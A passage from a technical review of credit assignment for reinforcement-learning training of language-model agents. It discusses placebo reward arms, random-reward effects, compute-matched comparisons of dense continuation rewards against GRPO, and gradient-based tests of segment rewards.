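Restoring only the text of a trajectory can change the credit estimates, even when there is no machine state to restore. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) studied the effect of replacing single tokens where a model was nearly undecided. It compared continuations from the model's saved internal state with a second set produced the same way, and with continuations produced after feeding the text back in as a new prompt. The first two sets disagreed on 9% to 23% of the credit estimates. Feeding the text back in raised the disagreement rate by another 14 to 28 percentage points.

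These rates come from token-level tests at especially sensitive points, so whole agent turns may be less affected. The rates still support Zhang's advice to measure this variation.

#### When the log leaves out the cause

Zhang's second result shows that without restored states, a log may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden condition is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the recorded history looks the same either way. The agent takes action 0 when the condition is 0 and action 1 when it is 1, and it always succeeds, so the log cannot show what the other action would have done.

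| Hidden condition | Recorded action and result | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 0 succeeds | Action 1 succeeds | Action 1 fails |
| 1 | Action 1 succeeds | Action 0 fails | Action 0 succeeds |

In world A, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 is worth +0.5. In world B, the same choice is worth −0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so more data of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

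This can happen only if the action depends on something missing from the log. A language-model agent chooses its action from its input text and random sampling. If the log contains that entire input, a hidden condition of the machine can influence the choice only through that input, and the average effect of an action can in principle be learned from outcomes. The policy gradient depends on this. In practice, logs may omit truncated tool output, images or context that the harness has summarized. Logging the agent's exact input at every turn removes an important source of ambiguity with little overhead.

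### The claim card and the reporting audit

Zhang proposes the CA-ID Card, a form on which researchers would state what their credit estimates mean. Its six entries, with possible answers for the wrong edit in parentheses, are the unit and the comparison (one edit compared with the agent's usual choice), the state held fixed (a snapshot of the container), how the alternative was produced (actual reruns), how the attempt continues (the same agent for up to 60 turns, with hidden tests), the uncertainty (an interval clustered by task), and how the credit enters training (an advantage for that turn's tokens). No independent group has yet tested whether the card improves research.

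The card distinguishes four levels of evidence. Reruns from a restored state are the strongest. Recorded comparisons come second, and can support causal claims if the log contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Alternatives simulated by a model are weaker, and scores that only predict the outcome are the weakest. If a judge passes the log-loss test, its scores are predictive, which can be enough to make it useful, but passing doesn't establish that the actions it scored highly caused success.

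Zhang also audited what 42 papers on credit assignment reported. Forty compared their method with a matched method that assigns credit to the whole attempt, and 39 tested the effect of removing or changing their own credit component. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Another 21 matched them in part, so some of their reported gain could come from the remaining differences. Only 10 papers repeated training to measure uncertainty, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The papers are not a random sample, and a missing detail doesn't mean a method fails.

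## Testing segment rewards by training: placebos and equal compute

A segment score can add information about recorded attempts and still fail to improve an agent when used in training. The recorded attempts come from one policy, but training changes the policy and can push it toward behavior the score overrates. With outcome-only training, the agent may also learn the same information from the average over many attempts, and the compute used for scoring could instead run more of those attempts.

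When training with the score improves the agent, the information in the score may not be the cause. Adding a reward also changes the size of the updates and the variety of the agent's outputs, and either change can raise accuracy. In the Dark Room experiments, for example, extra training on shuffled predictions helped at least as much as training on correct ones.

### Real gains with the wrong explanation

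In 2017 and 2018, several groups tried baselines $\phi(s,a)$ that depended on the action under credit, which an ordinary baseline may not, and added a correction term to keep the expected gradient the same:

$$\hat g=\big(\hat A-\phi(s,a)\big)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)+\nabla\,\mathbb E_{a\mid s}\big[\phi(s,a)\big].$$

Researchers who proposed action-dependent baselines reported faster learning and attributed it to lower variance. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) checked this explanation by splitting the variance into three parts. One comes from visiting only some states, one from sampling a single action in each state, and one from the chance events that follow. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part that comes from sampling the action. On a simulated humanoid trained with full returns, an ordinary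 baseline had already made that part small compared with the variance from later chance events. With generalized advantage estimation, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one had about the same variance as an ordinary learned baseline.

The gains in training were real, however. Tucker and colleagues read the published code for three of the methods and found that it differed from the papers in ways that reduced variance by adding bias. In experiments, they traced the gains to these differences. They also found that an ordinary value function that accounted for the remaining time did better than the action-dependent baseline.

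Random rewards are a more recent case. If a reward is independent of what the model wrote, so is the advantage $\hat A$ computed from it, and the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathbb E\big[\hat A\big]\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]=0.$$

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards, which raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards based on correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. Without a random-reward placebo, a researcher testing a new segment reward on the Qwen model could have credited it with a 20-point gain that rewards containing no information can also produce.

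The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping, which the derivation above leaves out. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.05 only to 0.06 before clipping removes its gradient, whereas a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Random updates can therefore reinforce the model's frequent behaviors, which helps if those behaviors are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are, and argues that accurate models gain more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

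Memorization may also explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer to examine whether the Qwen models saw the test problems before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that it links to memorized answers. However, it treats every question that changes from wrong to right as leaked, which would include any the model had learned to solve.

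Memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The response to a meaningless reward depends on the model, so a placebo result from one model is weak evidence about another.

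The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Results also varied widely between runs. In a version of the shared-answers experiment with a different set of answers, one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain was 4.5 points. A team that trained one seed per method could easily mistake such a run for a large improvement due to the method.

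Underestimating the starting model's performance can also make training appear more effective than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who include *Spurious Rewards* among the claims they examine, argue that training should at least beat putting worked examples in the original model's prompt, which requires no training.

### Six arms

An experiment can separate these explanations by training six versions of the agent, called arms, from the same starting weights on the same tasks.

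| Arm | What comparing it with the real segment reward tests |
|---|---|
| Real segment reward | |
| Outcome only | Whether the segment reward helps at all |
| Same rewards, shuffled within each trajectory | Whether it matters which segment gets which reward |
| One constant per trajectory, with the same total | Whether a single score per attempt would do as well |
| Learned value baseline | Whether a critic trained on the verdicts gives the same gain |
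| Outcome only, retuned | Whether a better learning rate gives the same gain |

In the successful bug repair, the extra credits that training adds to the outcome credit might look like this:

| Segment | Real | Shuffled | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.15 |
| Makes a wrong edit | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.15 |
| Reads the failed test | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.15 |
| Writes the repair that passes | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.15 |

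All three columns add up to 0.6. If segments differ in length, the totals over tokens should match, because the update sums over tokens.

The constant arm keeps any information about which attempts were better and removes only the differences between segments. This matters most when a judge scores a group in which every attempt failed, because ranking those attempts may be useful even if the judge can't identify the step that went wrong. If the constant does as well as the real reward, one score per attempt is enough. For a reward based on changes in value, the total is the outcome minus the starting value, so the constant arm should behave much like outcome-only training.

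The retuned arm is necessary because an extra reward often makes updates larger, which can speed up learning as a higher learning rate would. The segment-reward arm should get the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favor the retuned arm.

Shuffling is an imperfect placebo because it keeps the sizes of the credits but can change the size of the update. Credits that reinforced each other in their original places may cancel after shuffling, so researchers should record how far each arm moves from the starting policy. The arms also soon produce different trajectories, so later differences may come from what each agent has trained on.

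Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, shows how large that effect can be. Two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model played a simple game. The first copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the second received the same sequence of rewards regardless of its answers. Across eight such pairs, the first copies gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the second copies in 634. The first copies then learned a new task faster, but this may have been because they had practiced different answers. Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers, and the copy whose rewards depended on those answers still learned faster. Models trained with a segment reward and with its placebo could likewise share the same recorded trajectories for a few updates, although a longer run would need new ones.

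The first experiment also included copies that got no rewards during the game. They learned the new task about as fast as the twins, so the difference arose mostly because meaningful rewards helped, not because meaningless ones hurt. The outcome-only arm can be used to separate the same two effects for segment rewards. If training with the real rewards beats training with the shuffled ones but not outcome-only training, the shuffled rewards hurt and the real ones didn't help.

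### The continuation reward at equal updates, tokens and time

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 1,668 training runs on six small models. They fixed the hypotheses and main comparisons of each study in advance. Some runs tested dense rewards, and others tested ways of choosing training problems. The main dense-reward experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with numeric answers. Each update used 8 problems, with 8 solutions per problem.

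The dense reward came from continuations, as in VinePPO, with four sampled from each of five evenly spaced cuts per solution. Training added each segment's credit to GRPO's advantage.

The continuations used 91% of all the tokens that the model generated. This follows from the design. On average, half the solution remains after a cut, so $k$ continuations at each of five cuts produce about $2.5k$ solutions' worth of text, and their share of all the text is

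$$\frac{2.5k}{1+2.5k}.$$

For $k=4$, this is 10 parts in 11. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the continuation reward 50.

After the same 50 updates, the continuation reward led GRPO by 1.5 points. When both had used the full token budget, it trailed by 14.3. The deficit was 7.8 points at equal training time, a comparison that used 12 new seeds and stopped both methods when the continuation runs reached their token budget. Those new seeds also tested smaller numbers of continuations:

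| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Lead at equal updates | Lead at equal tokens | Lead at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller in time than in tokens because the model never trains on the continuations, and the GPU can generate them in large batches. GRPO spent about 60% of its time on updates. Using fewer continuations helped because most of the noise in the update came from other sources. With four continuations per cut, their random variation accounted for 4% of the update's average squared size.

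The 14.3-point gap probably overstates how much worse the reward itself is. Singh and colleagues chose a learning rate that stayed stable over hundreds of updates, which may be too low for a run of 50. In a three-seed pilot, taking four optimizer steps on each batch instead of one lowered GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 points but raised the continuation reward's by 7.7. That left the continuation reward about 7 points behind one-step GRPO.

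The limit of 380 tokens per solution also mattered because it cut off 73% of the initial model's solutions. Much of the early learning was therefore learning to finish within the limit, and GRPO had many more updates in which to do so. With a limit of 768 tokens, which cut off 20%, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

With the longer limit, Singh and colleagues also let each method train for as long as GRPO took to use its token budget. None of the dense rewards beat GRPO, but those that used less compute came close. The reward with four continuations per cut trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one continuation it trailed by 1.1, but the interval ran from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. A version closer to VinePPO, which used only the value differences and took four steps per batch, also trailed by 1.1. A version that trained on the continuations as well as scoring them trailed by 5.2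 because its updates were so slow.

The experiments on choosing problems show why a retuned arm is useful. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, training on problems with a predicted success rate near 50% raised accuracy by 1.9 points across 24 seeds. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on the same seeds raised it by the same amount. Retuning doesn't explain the continuation reward's results in the same way, because doubling the rate made GRPO 3.4 points worse on the problems used in the dense-reward experiments.

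A lenient verifier could also have distorted the comparisons. It took the last number in a solution as the final answer if the model hadn't marked one, and in some runs the model gradually stopped marking its answers. A strict verifier stopped this without lowering accuracy.

### When an update goes beyond reweighting whole attempts

If a dense reward only makes some solutions count more than others, a single weight per solution could have the same effect. Singh and colleagues test for this using the geometry of the update. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$ in solution $i$, and let $q_i=\sum_j s_{i,j}$. Any method that gives each solution a single weight $a_i$ produces the update $\sum_i a_i q_i$. Let $V$ be the set of all such updates.

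A dense reward gives each token its own credit $c_{i,j}$ and produces the update $d=\sum_{i,j}c_{i,j}s_{i,j}$, which may lie outside $V$. For example, if the batch is a single solution of two tokens with credits +1 and −1, the credits sum to zero but the update is $s_1-s_2$, which is not a multiple of $s_1+s_2$ unless the two gradients are collinear. If all the token gradients in a batch are linearly independent, the update stays in $V$ only when all tokens within each solution get the same credit. The constant arm always stays in $V$ because it assigns credit this way.

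Leaving $V$ doesn't make an update better. Split $d$ into its projection onto $V$, written $d_V$, and the remainder $d_\perp$. If $\nabla J$ is the true gradient of accuracy, then for a small step the benefit of using $d$ instead of $d_V$ is proportional to

$$\langle\nabla J,\,d-d_V\rangle=\langle(\nabla J)_\perp,\,d_\perp\rangle.$$

Only the parts of the update and $\nabla J$ outside $V$ matter, so the test measures the cosine between them. For the real continuation reward, the cosine averaged 0.84 over four batches. Shuffling the same rewards within each solution, as a control, gave a cosine of −0.01, although even more of the shuffled update lay outside $V$. But the estimate of $\nabla J$ came from a separate set of continuations, so the high cosine mainly means that two independent sets gave similar estimates of which segments helped.

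Training with the reward could lower accuracy even when the cosine was high. In separate runs of 32 updates, adding the reward with a small weight gave results within 3 points of GRPO over 14 seeds, but a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The cosine stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell, so the reward was still pointing in the right direction. With the large weight, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with the small weight, and its outputs became much more random.

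With a weight slightly below that, the real reward ended 7.4 points behind the shuffled one over five seeds, probably because shuffled credits largely cancel from one update to the next while consistent credits add up. A reward can therefore do worse than its placebo because the weight is too high for it, so the comparison should cover several weights.

These 32-update runs also included a set of hard problems on which, in about 89% of groups, every attempt had the same outcome, nearly always failure. Over three seeds, GRPO gained 2.6 points and the version with the dense reward lost 1.7. The credits in this test summed to zero within each solution, so they could not rank one failed attempt above another, and the experiment does not show whether such a ranking would have helped.

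#### Predicting the size of the gain

A second gradient test also takes noise into account. If the objective is smooth with constant $L$, a step of size $\eta$ along a noisy update $u$ has an expected gain of at least

$$\eta\,\mathbb E\langle u,\nabla J\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb E\|u\|^2.$$

Choosing the best $\eta$ gives a gain proportional to

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E\langle u,\nabla J\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb E\|u\|^2},$$

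which Singh and colleagues call efficiency. The reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. Per token, the test correctly ranked the three continuation rewards. When the researchers used efficiency to predict accuracy during training, however, the predictions were too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points for all five rewards they checked. Such a test can rule out a very expensive reward, but it can't confirm a gain of a point or two.

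### A cheap critic, and one set of scores used two ways

A critic can estimate each segment's credit without sampling continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a linear model to predict success from the policy's internal activations at each cut, and refitted it after every update. One version credited each segment with the change in predicted success over that segment, while the other only subtracted the prediction as a baseline.

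| Critic, 24 seeds | Lead over GRPO at equal tokens | Lead at equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Baseline only | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The baseline's lead of 0.7 appeared only at the final evaluation. Calculating the activations and fitting the critic added about 24% to the training time, and counting that time turns the lead into a deficit. The critic was also weak. Its mean squared error at the start of training was 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always predicting the average value. The results are therefore weak evidence against the full-size critics that did better than group averages at small batch sizes in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

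A three-seed pilot used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model's scores either as step rewards or as a baseline. With step rewards, accuracy collapsed to about 4%, and adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. With the baseline, accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's 40.8%. This fits the theory that a poor baseline adds noise while a poor reward changes what the policy learns.

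### From short math answers to agents

The main experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and all the main dense-reward runs used Qwen models, the family in which random rewards had large effects. The tasks were math problems with short answers, not agent tasks. The 32-update runs included a 7-billion-parameter model, but no dense reward beat the average gain from outcome rewards alone on that model. Single runs with another model, Phi-4, gained 8 and 9 points more with the dense reward, but no one has repeated them with more seeds.

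The continuation rewards also differed from published methods. VinePPO, for example, runs more continuations from each cut and starts from models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues call their versions adaptations, so their results don't refute VinePPO's gains over GRPO in its original setting.

The costs would be different for an agent. Let $g$ be the time to produce one attempt, including time spent waiting for the environment, let $u$ be the time to train on it, and let $m$ be the amount of continuation per attempt, counted in full attempts. If continuations run no faster than ordinary attempts, an update with the continuation reward takes

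$$\frac{g(1+m)+u}{g+u}=1+m\,\frac{g}{g+u}$$

times as long as an outcome-only update. In the math runs, $m$ was about 10 and generation took 39% of GRPO's time, which gives a factor of 4.9. The measured factor was about 3.8, thanks to efficient batching.

For the earlier example of a 60-turn agent with continuations every ten turns, $m$ is 14. If producing attempts takes 80% of the time, the factor is about 12, and it approaches 15 as environment time takes up more of the total. In the math runs, fast continuations gave an advantage at equal time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for test suites would lose most of that advantage, so the results at equal tokens are a better guide to the resources it would need. Running the continuations in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce sandbox hours, so those belong in the budget too.

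A single update with continuations should then be compared with a dozen outcome-only updates, or with one outcome-only update that uses a dozen times as many attempts. Extra attempts can help on hard tasks. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 96 has a 62% chance. The continuation reward could still do better on long tasks if its lead per update were much larger there than in math. This is possible because a single verdict is a noisier signal over 60 turns than over a few hundred tokens, but no one has measured it at equal compute.

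Environment time has the opposite effect with a critic, because a critic never runs the environment. If waiting for the environment made each outcome-only update ten times as long, an overhead of 24% would shrink to 2.4%, and comparing at equal time would be almost the same as comparing at equal tokens. A full-size critic would add more overhead, since it must read and train on every long trajectory.

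An LLM judge doesn't need the environment either, but counting only generated tokens would miss most of the compute it uses. A judge that scores each of 60 turns and rereads the history every time reads about 30 times the length of the trajectory per attempt, unless the system can reuse its earlier computation. A fair budget for the six arms therefore includes the tokens models read and write, GPU time and environment time.
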